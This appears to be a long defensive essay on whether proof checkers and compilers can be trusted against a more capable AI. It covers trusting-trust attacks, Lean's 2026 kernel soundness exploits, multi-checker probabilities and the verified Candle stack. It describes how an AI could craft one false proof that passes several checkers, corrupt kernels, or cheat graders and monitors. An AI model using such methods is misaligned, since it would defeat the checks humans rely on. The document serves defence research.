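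Guix 1.5 is the first numbered release since the chain was announced, and Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More* describes it as three years in the making. *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) presents another route, which uses pnut, a C compiler that can run inside a shell (the program that carries out typed commands on Unix-like systems). Pnut starts from readable source and any standard shell, and Huberdeau reports that it can now build tcc. Many people have written shells independently, so an attacker would have to corrupt every shell that a defender might choose.

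### What the 357 bytes leave out

A Guix user has to trust more than the 357-byte seed. To start each program in the chain and give it the right files, Guix uses a driver, an executable of about 25 MiB, which is some 73,000 times the size of the seed. The diagram in the GNU Mes manual shows this driver separately, below the chain. A developer in the mailing-list thread *GNU Mes 0.27 released* explains that the early steps need such help only because of how Guix packages the source, and that they can run without it once the source is unpacked. So people could probably run the early steps, where a corrupted tool would be most dangerous, without the driver.

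The Linux kernel is a bigger problem. It loads every program in the chain and reads every file for them, so a corrupted kernel could show people the genuine source of hex0 but supply different contents when hex0 reads the file. When Guix announced the chain, it listed the kernel among the "daunting tasks" still ahead. The processor is also outside the chain, and rebuilding software cannot change it.

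People can reduce these risks by running the whole chain several times, on different kernels and on processors from different makers, and comparing the results. They could also simulate an x86 processor on another kind of chip. Both methods apply the reasoning behind double-compiling to the whole machine. The results can be compared only because the builds are reproducible.

### When the attacker may have reached every compiler

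Double-compiling fails if T and A carry the same hidden change. The match has to be exact, but this need not be hard for an attacker who corrupted both compilers. Thompson's change added its own source text whenever the compiler read the compiler's clean source. If T adds the same text when it reads S, then B1 is an accurate translation of the altered source. When B1 reads S, it adds the text again, and the result is identical to A.

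Wheeler admits this possibility but thinks the defender has the advantage. The attacker doesn't know which compiler the defender will pick as T, and so must corrupt many compilers, each of which must recognise its own source and that of all the others. A single compiler that the attacker missed would expose the attack. The defender can also write a new compiler and keep it secret. This isn't as hard as it sounds, because the new compiler has to compile only one program and can be slow.

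The argument rests partly on the assumption that corrupting many compilers takes too much work, which is a weak assumption if the attacker is a more capable AI that can do the work of thousands of programmers. If companies have also let it write code or run their build systems, it may have had access to most of the compilers in current use. Using five of those compilers as T instead of one would then add little protection. A secret compiler would help only if people wrote it without the AI, on machines the AI had not reached.

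The safest T is therefore a compiler on a disc locked away before the AI existed. Wheeler also recommends old compilers, because their developers could hardly have prepared them to recognise a program that nobody had written yet. The defence depends on showing that the disc is that old and that nobody has replaced it. Wheeler suggests using original media and comparing copies that different people kept independently. The test also needs a computer that the AI could not have reached, with no network connection and nothing else running.

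Old compilers often can't compile modern source. Even Intel's compiler, then new, couldn't easily compile several GCC versions that were years older. People could get around this by building their proof checker with a small, plain compiler such as tcc instead of the latest GCC, or by using a chain like Guix's to build a modern compiler from the old one in stages.

The Guix chain has its own weakness against a capable attacker, because Guix publishes every file in the chain and the files must stay the same for the results to be reproducible. A kernel that the AI had corrupted could store a list of these files and recognise them during a build, whereas Thompson's compiler had to recognise source code that its author had not seen. So the age of the kernel and the processor matters as much as the size of the seed. A kernel from before the AI existed is a better choice than a current one. It probably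 has more known security holes, but they matter less because the machine will not be on a network.

### Flaws written into the source

Even if both remedies succeed completely, they show only that an executable does what its source code prescribes, and the source may still be wrong. For example, a checker that should accept a proof of contradiction only after finding a conflict might contain the C line "if (conflict == 1) accept". In C, a double equals sign compares two values, while a single one stores a value. If the programmer leaves out one equals sign, the line stores 1 in "conflict", treats that as true, and accepts every time it runs. Neither remedy would detect this mistake, because the executable carries out the line as written.

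Flaws can also enter through the source of an earlier compiler. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds a self-copying change to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the executable of version 3 is corrupted although its source is clean. Double-compiling that starts from the source of version 2 won't catch this, because B1 will also contain the change. So people must read the source of every compiler along the way, or use a T that can compile version 3 directly.

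The same is true of the Guix chain, where anything hidden in the source of an early step could spread to all the later ones. A person can read hex0 in an afternoon, but reading GCC would take far longer. Age helps again here, because people wrote and published GCC 2.95.3 and 4.9.4 long before any AI could have contributed to them. To exploit a flaw in those versions, an AI would have to find one that was already there or replace the archived copies.

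Wheeler suggests countering deliberately misleading source code by reformatting it automatically before reading it, forbidding constructs that people commonly misread, and searching it with tools the attacker has never seen. These measures work against many of the tricks in the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does harm. But the contestants are human, and nobody knows how many more tricks a more capable AI could find. Both remedies for a corrupted compiler also miss honest mistakes in a proof checker's source, just as they miss deliberately misleading code.

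## False proofs accepted by Lean and Rocq in 2026

In 2026 people began using AI models to look for mistakes in the source code of proof checkers, and found that they were common. Early in the year a researcher working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. In March Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that independent kernels would catch errors of this kind, since several programs written by different people would all have to accept the false proof. In July, however, somebody published a false proof that two independent kernels accepted.

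### Trouble around the kernel

Some ways to fool Lean don't involve its kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of tests for AI provers, describes a bug in "apply?", a command that looks for a theorem to finish a proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the command could report success when no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. The study also warns about native_decide, a feature that settles a question by running a compiled program and accepting the result. Accepting a proof that uses native_decide requires trusting Lean's whole compiler, and errors in compiled code have led to proofs of "false".

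In April, Kiran Gopinathan found a fault in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. The runtime could use memory beyond the space it had reserved. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the fault was found by fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, which means running it on many unusual inputs. The proof of correctness did not rule out the fault because it covered the zlib code and not the runtime.

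Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, guards against many such tricks. It accepts only a conservative list of axioms and forbids native_decide. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, the developer said that it would withstand known attacks, barring a bug in the kernel, and that it was designed with some still-theoretical attacks in mind.

Patrick Hulin found one of July's kernel bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. The kernel checked that ordinary definitions contained no free variables, which are placeholders with no assigned meaning, but it did not check opaque definitions, whose values are hidden from later proofs. To exploit this, an attacker needed to run a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean processes a file and can construct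 definitions and proofs. The bug gave an attacker very little, because a hostile metaprogram in the kernel's process already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and Comparator keeps such metaprograms out of that process.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had earlier co-written a verified proof checker called Candle, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which had been open for nearly a century, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

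*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes long passages from de Moura's account of what happened next. On 28 July Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of "false" and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour, and Joachim Breitner, who also works on Lean, reviewed it and suggested improvements.

The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some definitions are nested, as when a tree consists of a node and a list of smaller trees. To handle these, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in this case a special-purpose "list of trees".

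Types can have parameters. For example, "list" has one for the type of its items. A phantom parameter is one that does not appear in the contents of the type's members. When the kernel generated its auxiliary type, it dropped phantom parameters along with the expressions the author had supplied for them, and it never checked those expressions. A proof could therefore use a nonsensical expression to reach a contradiction.

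Nobody would have triggered this bug by accident. Lean's frontend, which translates what people write into the kernel's language, checks such expressions and would have rejected this one. To get a false proof accepted, someone had to use a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel. But according to Lean's release notes of 28 July, the attack worked even against people who used Comparator.

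Nanoda did check the expression that Lean ignored, but it omitted a different check, on projections. A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the first number out of a pair, and it names the type of structure it applies to. The old Nanoda did not verify that name. A false proof could therefore pass both checkers if the expression that Lean ignored contained a projection with the wrong type name.

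| Checker | Examines the hidden expression | Verifies the type name in it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean before the fix | no | never gets that far | accepts |
| Nanoda, a week old | yes | no | accepts |
| Nanoda, up to date | yes | yes | rejects |

A blind spot is especially useful to an attacker. Lean's kernel ignored whatever was in this one, so the attacker could choose its contents solely to suit the other checker. Most bugs leave less freedom, because the expression that exploits one checker must also pass the other.

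Jeremy Chen had separately reported the Nanoda bug, and Nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks it was chance that two bugs that fitted together so well surfaced at almost the same time, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, instead attribute Nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots".

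De Moura's account contradicts DeMillo and Lipton on this episode, because the two kernels had unrelated bugs and each made a check that the other didn't. The evidence doesn't settle which of the other explanations is right, and more than one could be. If the model had read the report, it had to find only one new bug, and people could have protected themselves by updating Nanoda promptly. Breitner's hypothesis is more worrying in the long run, because it suggests that each stronger model will find bugs in many checkers at about the same time, however little code they share.

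### Three more routes to "false"

The developers then searched the kernel for similar faults. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list a dozen kernel repairs, some of them precautionary. Besides the Collatz bug, one other soundness bug could have affected people who used Comparator. It involved types that the kernel failed to recognise as possible propositions.

Soon afterwards Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove "false", which the company's internal models had found. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 list fixes for all three. Version 4.34.0, released in September, included the same fixes and added further defensive checks. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, all three attacks needed a deliberately constructed input.

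One exploit used the kernel's record of earlier equality checks. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by computation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b, and b with c, it then treated a and c as equal, even if testing them directly would have failed. Its result for a and c therefore depended on which checks it had run earlier. Either result would have been harmless if the kernel had used it consistently. But a carefully built input could use the inconsistency to make the kernel generate a rule whose statement disagreed with the computation attached to it, and then derive a contradiction. An OpenAI agent built two different false proofs this way, and Nanoda rejected both.

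Another attack got around the Lean kernel's rule against extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so if one could extract the number 0 from one proof and 1 from the other, it would follow that 0 = 1. To apply the rule, the kernel must determine whether a type is a proposition. It could not do this for some malformed expressions, and it should have rejected them. Instead it treated the types as non-propositions, so the rule didn't apply. Nanoda had the same bug and accepted the same false proof.

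The reference-counter bug was in the runtime, not the logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so after a few billion references it overflowed and wrapped round, like an old car's mileage counter. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using, and the kernel would read whatever new data filled that memory as if it were the old object. An attacker could use this to prove "false". The attack required at least 18 GB of free memory, presumably because so many references take up a lot of room. The fix freezes a counter once it overflows, so that the runtime never frees that object.

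Reading the kernel's source or proving it correct would not have revealed this bug, because the source was fine. The attack did not affect Nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime. Lean4Lean, a kernel that its developers are trying to prove correct, is written in Lean and runs on that runtime.

The August update also replaced GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using an old version, and old versions have bugs that can in rare cases make Lean's results unsound. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to the function that extracts part of a text string, and stresses that the kernel was sound. The company had found the fault while using GPT-5.6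 to review code.

### What a second checker is worth

Suppose that faults strike at random and that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false proof only one time in a million. In general:

P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)

If A and B are independent, a mistake by A doesn't change the chance that B will make it too, so the last factor is still one in a thousand. The summer's bugs give a rough idea of how independent Lean and Nanoda are. Five of these bugs could have affected people checking untrusted proofs with Lean's own kernel.

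| Bug in Lean | Fixed | Did Nanoda have the same bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters left unchecked (Collatz) | 28 July | No, though an old version had a different one that the same proof could exploit |
| Some possible propositions not recognised | 10 August | No |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | 21 August | No |
| Malformed types treated as "not a proposition" | 21 August | Yes |
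| Reference counter that wrapped round | 21 August | No |

Nanoda shared one of the five bugs with Lean's kernel. Suppose the kernel has a one in a thousand chance of accepting a false proof, and Nanoda would accept one in five of the false proofs that the kernel accepts. The chance that both accept a false proof is then one in 5,000, rather than the one in a million we would get if each failed independently at the same rate. Adding Nanoda would make users five times safer instead of a thousand times. Five bugs are far too few for a reliable estimate, and people found them by searching rather than by random sampling, but the chance that Nanoda shares a kernel bug is surely much higher than one in a thousand.

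Checkers are even more likely to share a bug when one copies code from another. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its developers had ported the affected code from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Lean4Lean as "not really an independent implementation". Sonanoda, another checker, began as a copy of Nanoda's code, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, and adds a shortcut for comparing proofs. Running both Nanoda and Sonanoda would protect against little more than errors in that shortcut.

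All this assumes that false proofs arrive at random. A more capable AI that wanted to cheat would look for a flaw in each checker and build one file to exploit them all, so what matters is whether it can find those flaws. Say that it has a given chance of finding a usable flaw in any one checker, independently of the others, and that it can always combine the flaws in a single file. The chance that it can fool every checker is then:

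| Number of checkers | If it finds a flaw in 10% of checkers | If it finds a flaw in 90% of checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |

Each added checker cuts the risk of accepting a false proof tenfold if the attacker is weak, but a strong attacker still has about a one in three chance of getting a false proof past ten checkers. This is true even though the checkers share no copied code and their flaws are independent, because more skill helps an attacker against every checker at once.

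Flaws in different kernels do not always combine. A file that exploits a flaw in one kernel usually has to pass all the kernels without that flaw, and with ten of them this could be very hard. This is the best argument for having many kernels. People can also make such a file harder to find by keeping one kernel secret, much as Wheeler suggested for compilers, because an AI cannot test its file against a program it has never seen.

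### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner was already building a public test of Lean's checkers in January. In a discussion from that month in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Breitner described a restricted setting in which a checker only has to decide whether a text file containing an exported proof is good or bad. This excludes metaprograms and tampering with files, and Breitner said the project addressed only part of the problem.

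By late November the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 entries, including checkers written in Fortran, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. It ran them on 97 invalid proofs, about twice as many as in an earlier version, and on a larger number of valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Six of these, written in five different programming languages, accepted the same one, which concerns the rules that the kernel generates for nested inductive types. Some of the six are clearly related (one is called nanoclo and another nanoclo-fortran), but probably not all. People who write checkers separately can still make the same mistake, because some parts of Lean's logic are hard for everyone. The number of programming languages or authors is therefore a poor measure of independence.

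The Arena helps people check whether any accepted theorem depended on these bugs, because such a theorem should fail when the repaired kernel checks it again. Nanoda and the repaired official kernel both accept all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which is 5.9 GB when exported. They also both accept a 1.5 GB proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which describe fluid flow.

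No accepted theorem is known to have depended on any of the 2026 bugs in Lean or Rocq, but rechecking can rule this out only for rechecked proofs and known bugs. In October, OpenAI released over 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's catalogue listed the review status of these proofs as unchecked. OpenAI later withdrew or revised several manuscripts because of errors, but nobody has traced those errors to a faulty kernel.

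### More kernels, or smaller ones

De Moura concluded from the Collatz episode that checking with an independent kernel still works. The false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected it. Lean's developers promised more testing and more independent checkers. This is reasonable, but the Nanoda bug was public before Kumar published, so anyone who relies on a second kernel has to install its fixes before an attacker who reads the bug reports can exploit the bugs.

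Paulson would put less in the kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, opens with the mock news that somebody has refuted the Collatz conjecture. Paulson says this is not meant as gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which Paulson helped to create. But Isabelle and HOL Light do not build complicated inductive types into their kernels. They follow Milner's design, in which code outside the kernel constructs these types from a few basic rules and cannot produce a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long.

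Lean's history supports Paulson. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers added arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections to the kernel, mainly for speed, and soundness bugs followed. These features account for much of the trouble in 2026. The Collatz proof relied on one bug in nested inductive types and another in projections. The mistake that Lean and Nanoda shared allowed a forbidden projection, and the old GMP library did arithmetic on large numbers. However, no AI model searched Lean 3's kernel the way models searched Lean 4's.

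A smaller kernel would not have prevented the reference-counter bug, because any kernel on the same runtime, even one of 500 lines, could have been exposed to it. Moving features out of the kernel also usually makes proofs longer and slower to check. That matters to mathematicians who want an answer in seconds, but less to people who check a few important claims by an AI and can wait a week for the result, so Paulson's advice seems better for them than for most Lean users. They could also follow de Moura's advice and write several small kernels.

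DeMillo and Lipton think machine-checked proof is a dead end. In a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a proof by reading, criticising and reusing it, and they see the events of 2026 as confirmation. They argue that a machine-checked proof nobody can read provides one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and no understanding. This objection has some force for mathematics. But people who want to know whether a program can let an unapproved copy of an AI through are asking a yes-or-no question, and one reliable bit would answer it.

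Their doubts about whether that bit is reliable are more convincing. Their list of what people must trust rightly includes the compiler and the operating system, though it wrongly adds the reasoning of the AI that wrote the proof. They are also right that one false lemma in a shared library could make everything built on it worthless, and that the risk grows as AI systems add proofs that nobody reads. Mathematicians can recheck all of Mathlib after every repair and discard whatever fails, since this takes the official kernel about 34 minutes of computing time and the fastest entry in the Arena about one minute. Rechecking helps less when the proof is part of an agreement with an AI. If people let the AI start a copy of itself because of a proof, and a repaired kernel rejects that proof a month later, the copy has already been running for a month.

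### A bet on the next false proof

Later in 2026 two people who work on formal methods bet $256 on whether something worse than the Collatz proof would appear within a year. The bet resolves "yes" if somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result and the proof passes Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also spend time on the proof and take at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a statement that differs subtly from the intended one.

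The person betting on "yes" has a background in computer security and about eight years' experience with formal methods. AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean proofs, because a computer can grade them, and models trained by trial and error regularly learn to cheat the grading. A model trained against both Lean's kernel and an AI monitor would also be learning to deceive people. Creative attacks on computers have surprised experts for decades, so the bettor expects some of the cheating to get past a quick human review.

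The opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs and more AI systems that exploit them. The disagreement is about how long an expert would take to detect such an exploit. Lean lets people inspect a proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel tends to fail some other inspection. If someone enters the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source code, the frontend immediately reports an error. The code needed to bypass the frontend is distinctive enough to find with a text search. A proof that passes Comparator also leaves an exported file that cannot run code, so experts can safely examine it for as long as they like.

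This is a good reply to a compact trick like Kumar's. It is weaker if the AI spreads the trick over millions of ordinary-looking lines, and the metaprogrammer admits that a flaw hidden in a very large proof is a real worry. The bet also concerns proofs that would make news, which experts would be eager to check for errors. Hardly anyone would be interested in a proof that a routine update to a guard program is safe, so a false one might go undetected for much longer than 48 hours.

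## Candle, a proof checker proved correct down to its machine code

Candle is a proof assistant whose developers proved it correct, including the machine code that the processor runs. Nobody had proved that the programs behind the false proofs of 2026 were correct. Candle is a version of HOL Light, and it checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), which allows statements about functions and properties as well as individual things. The developers wrote their proof in another proof assistant, HOL4. Candle's name combines HOL Light with CakeML, the programming language it is written in. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) gives an extended account of the system, which first appeared in 2022.

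Earlier projects had proved kernels for higher-order logic correct, but never a whole proof assistant. The difference matters because, as Abrahamsson points out, a kernel of a few hundred lines runs on a far more complex implementation of OCaml or a similar language. In Milner's design, that implementation also stops other code from making up theorems, so a bug in it could let false theorems through even if the kernel is correct.

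### From the rules to the whole program

The proof starts with the logic. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016), Kumar, Arthan and colleagues gave every HOL statement a precise meaning in terms of sets. A type stands for a non-empty set, and each term of that type for a member of the set. They then proved that each of HOL Light's rules leads from true statements only to true statements. This was easy for the rule that derives s = u from s = t and t = u, but much harder for the rules about substitution and definitions. An earlier proof, which Harrison described in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), left out definitions, so it would have missed the flaw in early HOL, which was in the rule for definitions.

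Kumar and colleagues next wrote the kernel as a set of mathematical functions in HOL4, closely following HOL Light's source code. One of these functions, ASSUME, takes an input p and returns the theorem "if p, then p". This makes sense only if p is a proposition, so ASSUME reports an error if p is anything else, such as a number. For every function in the kernel, they proved that well-formed inputs can produce only theorems that follow by the rules. A tool then translated the functions into CakeML and, for each one, generated a proof that the translation computes the same results.

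The third part of the proof covers code that users add. Like Lean, Candle runs users' programs alongside its kernel. It compiles each one while running and loads the machine code into the same process. Abrahamsson and Candle's other developers proved that no such program can create a false theorem.

Candle rejects any program that tries to construct a theorem without calling the kernel. Its developers showed that at every step of the programs it allows, all the theorems in memory follow by the rules. Most steps only move existing values around. New theorems can come only from calls to the kernel, which the proof about the kernel covers.

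Candle's correctness proof doesn't cover the code that displays formulas on the screen. Users can replace that code, and any program can print text that looks like a theorem. The kernel therefore has an output channel that no other code may use. It prints a theorem there together with its context, which lists every definition and axiom in force. The format is hard to read but unambiguous.

People checking the AI's proof about the guard would have to read that context. Higher-order logic lets users add axioms, so the AI's proof could add the axiom "the guard never lets an unapproved copy through" and derive its promise in one step. Candle would correctly accept this proof, because the promise follows from the axiom. The printed context would include the axiom, along with any strange definition of "copy".

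### The theorem about the machine code

The last part of the proof is the correctness of the CakeML compiler. Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, note that tests had found flaws in every compiler examined, except in the verified part of one called CompCert. CakeML's developers proved that if a source program cannot fail with a type error, its machine code does only what the source program could have done, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.

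Putting the four parts together gives a theorem that, with some details left out, looks like this:

If ready(m) and r ∈ runs(m), then every text w that r sends to the kernel's channel is print(C, s) for some C and s such that C ⊢ s.

Here m is the computer's starting state, and ready(m) means that Candle's machine code is in memory and the processor is about to run it. The set runs(m) contains everything the computer might then do, including runs that never end. C is a context, s is a statement, and C ⊢ s means that s follows from C by the rules of higher-order logic. In words, the kernel's channel carries only genuine theorems, whatever programs the users add.

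Candle's correctness proof covers memory management and arithmetic on large numbers, the two jobs in which Lean's reference-counter and GMP bugs arose. CakeML has its own code for both. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) lists a verified garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, and a library for large numbers among the parts of CakeML's first version. If the checker runs out of memory, it stops without accepting anything, which is a nuisance but safe for the human side of an agreement.

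### Compiling the compiler inside a proof

Thompson's attack depends on people running an old compiler's executable to build a new compiler. CakeML's developers avoided this by doing the compilation as a proof.

In HOL4, the CakeML compiler is a mathematical function, "compile", that takes a program and returns a list of bytes. HOL4 can compute its value for a particular program P much as it would prove that 2 + 2 = 4, by applying definitions one step at a time. The result is a theorem of the form compile(P) = B, where B is the complete machine code. Combining this theorem with the proof that "compile" is correct gives a theorem about what B does that doesn't mention the compiler. Candle's developers produced its machine code this way.

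The compiler can also compile itself. The tool that translated Candle's kernel turns the function "compile" into a CakeML program, Q, with a proof that Q computes the same function. HOL4 then computes compile(Q). The resulting bytes are an executable CakeML compiler, and the theorem guarantees that they implement "compile". According to Myreen, CakeML was the first project to do this entirely inside a proof assistant.

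This removes most of the trusting-trust problem, because the new CakeML executable has no older one from which to inherit a hidden change. It also makes the build reproducible by definition, because compile(Q) has a single mathematical value, and anyone who computes it correctly on any computer will get the same bytes.

An attacker could still target HOL4, which runs on an ordinary implementation of ML. A corrupted version of that implementation could recognise HOL4's kernel and make it accept a false equation, compile(Q) = B′, where B′ contains a hidden change. But the attacker would then have to fool everyone who repeats the calculation with different software.

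The calculation is long. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025) describes a function for rapid calculation that Candle's developers added to its kernel and proved sound. They then copied the function into HOL4 with minor changes, and it made working out the main part of the compiler about ten times faster. Enlarging Candle's kernel for speed was safer than enlarging Lean's because the developers extended Candle's proof to cover the addition, although the copy in HOL4 has no such proof of its own.

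### What the theorem assumes

Candle's machine code cannot print anything on its own. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists a C compiler and a recent x86-64 Linux machine among the requirements. A file of C code connects the kernel's channel to the outside world, and users can edit that file to choose where theorems go. By default they go with all other output, so a hostile proof script could print a fake theorem among the real ones. People checking the AI's proofs should send the channel to a separate file. A corrupted C compiler could also alter the connecting code so that it replaced a harmless theorem with one the AI had chosen, so it would be sensible to test the compiler by Wheeler's method.

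The theorem also assumes that Linux loads the right bytes and that nothing tampers with them afterwards. Proving this would mean proving much of an operating system correct.

The proof relies on a formal model of what each processor instruction does. If the model is wrong about an instruction, the theorem may not hold for a real computer. Kanabar (2023) reduced this risk for Armv8, the design behind many phone chips, by proving the CakeML compiler correct against an official specification of it. Candle's installation instructions are for x86-64, though, so people who follow them don't benefit from this.

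Because of Gödel's theorem, getting from "follows by the rules" to "true" requires an assumption about sets. The argument also depends on HOL4, which checked it, and on the definitions in the theorem, which people have to read. Experts make mistakes in such definitions. While proving HOL's rules sound, Kumar and colleagues found several errors in an older formal account of the same logic, written for the ProofPower proof assistant.

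### Adding a processor to the proof

A processor can also be proved correct. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed a simple general-purpose processor named Silver and wrote its circuit in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They proved that the circuit carries out Silver's instructions correctly, meaning that for any number k, the circuit reaches the state that the first k instructions should produce after some number of clock cycles.

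They joined this to the proof of the CakeML compiler. Their main example is a program that counts words. If the program and its input are in memory at the start, the circuit eventually halts, and its output is the correct count or, if it ran out of memory, the beginning of the correct output. They ran the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. They also applied the method to a proof checker and to the CakeML compiler.

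Silver needs no operating system, so nobody has to trust Linux. Lööw and colleagues wrote a small amount of code to handle input and output, and proved that correct as well. But all the input has to be in memory before the program starts, and there is room for only about 5 MB. The AI's proof about the guard is several gigabytes, so it would need a much larger version of the machine.

The proof does not establish that someone has loaded the right program or that the memory behaves as the model describes. It also does not cover Vivado, the commercial program that Lööw and colleagues used to turn the Verilog into a configuration for the chip. A corrupted copy of Vivado could add a hidden circuit to a design whose Verilog was flawless, just as a corrupted compiler could add hidden code to a program. Myreen reports that Lööw later wrote a verified program that does part of this job by translating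 some Verilog designs into a netlist, which is a list of components and their connections. Other software still has to fit the netlist onto the chip, and nobody can prove by mathematics alone that a physical chip matches its design.

### Gödel's limit

Candle could not make HOL4 unnecessary by checking the proof of its own correctness, because a checker that accepts everything would accept that proof too. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits even a perfect checker, because its logic, if consistent, contains no proof of its own consistency for it to check.

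Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers, G, that amounts to "this logic does not prove G".

1. Suppose the logic proves G. That proof is a finite object, so the logic can also confirm that it exists. But this contradicts G, so the logic proves both G and its negation and is inconsistent.
2. So if the logic is consistent, it does not prove G. And that is what G claims, so G is true.
3. The reasoning in steps 1 and 2 is elementary enough to carry out inside the logic. The logic therefore proves "if this logic is consistent, then G".
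4. If the logic also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G. By step 1, it would then be inconsistent.

This doesn't rule out what Kumar and colleagues did in HOL4, whose logic is essentially the same as HOL Light's, because they proved something weaker than consistency. They showed that the rules preserve truth in any universe of sets that has certain properties. This holds even if no such universe exists. Concluding that HOL never proves "false" requires at least one such universe, so they explicitly assume that some universe satisfies Zermelo's axioms for set theory and contains an infinite set.

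The infinite set is the only obstacle. Without it, they could build a universe out of whole numbers, by counting n as a member of m if the nth binary digit of m is 1 (numbering the digits from zero, starting on the right). The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it stands for the set whose members are 0 and 2. Every number has finitely many digits equal to 1, so every set in this universe is finite. HOL can therefore prove that a version of HOL without infinite sets is consistent. Harrison had already proved a similar result, and had also proved full HOL consistent using an added axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. *New paper* (2015), a post by the AI safety research institute MIRI, reports that Fallenstein and Kumar later derived the universe of sets from a simpler axiom.

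Another way to avoid an extra assumption about sets is to verify a checker for a weaker logic. Milawa, an earlier proof assistant, has also been proved correct down to its machine code. Kumar and colleagues explain that its logic is weak enough to fit inside HOL, so the proof in HOL4 didn't need the extra assumption. Trusting that proof still requires believing that HOL, the logic of the system that checked it, is consistent, although the theorem itself doesn't state this as an assumption.

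People negotiating with a more capable AI shouldn't worry much about this. The assumption behind HOL is weaker than the set theory mathematicians ordinarily rely on. An AI might discover a contradiction in the assumption that people had missed for a century, but it could not have put one there. It could, however, have tampered with HOL4.

### Why relying on HOL4 is an improvement

HOL4 is unverified, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is more complex than the program they used it to verify. A sceptic might say that they have only replaced one program that people must trust with another. Kang and Kim make a similar point about safety proofs in general, which they think move the risk elsewhere without removing it completely.

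The new position is still much better, because HOL4 has to check only one proof correctly, the proof that Candle is correct, and people wrote it. An AI that submits proofs to an unverified checker can search for a file that triggers one of the checker's bugs, as Lean's users found in 2026. A bug in HOL4 matters only if the people who wrote the Candle proof relied on it without noticing. Harrison thought this unlikely for a similar proof in HOL Light, since the bug would have to go unnoticed everywhere else and then affect that one proof.

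That argument fails if the AI wrote the proof of Candle's correctness, because the AI could have looked for a bug in HOL4 and deliberately exploited it. Harrison's other argument is stronger in this case. HOL Light could record its proofs in a form that Isabelle could check, and Isabelle is organised so differently that it is unlikely to have the same bugs. Kumar and colleagues say that HOL4 proofs can also be exported for another system to check, so nobody has to trust HOL4 in particular.

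A clever attacker might still find one file that several checkers wrongly accept. But people have to settle whether Candle is correct only once, before the agreement starts, so they can spend years on it, write new checkers for the purpose, and keep some of them secret. They would not have that much time for each new proof about the guard.

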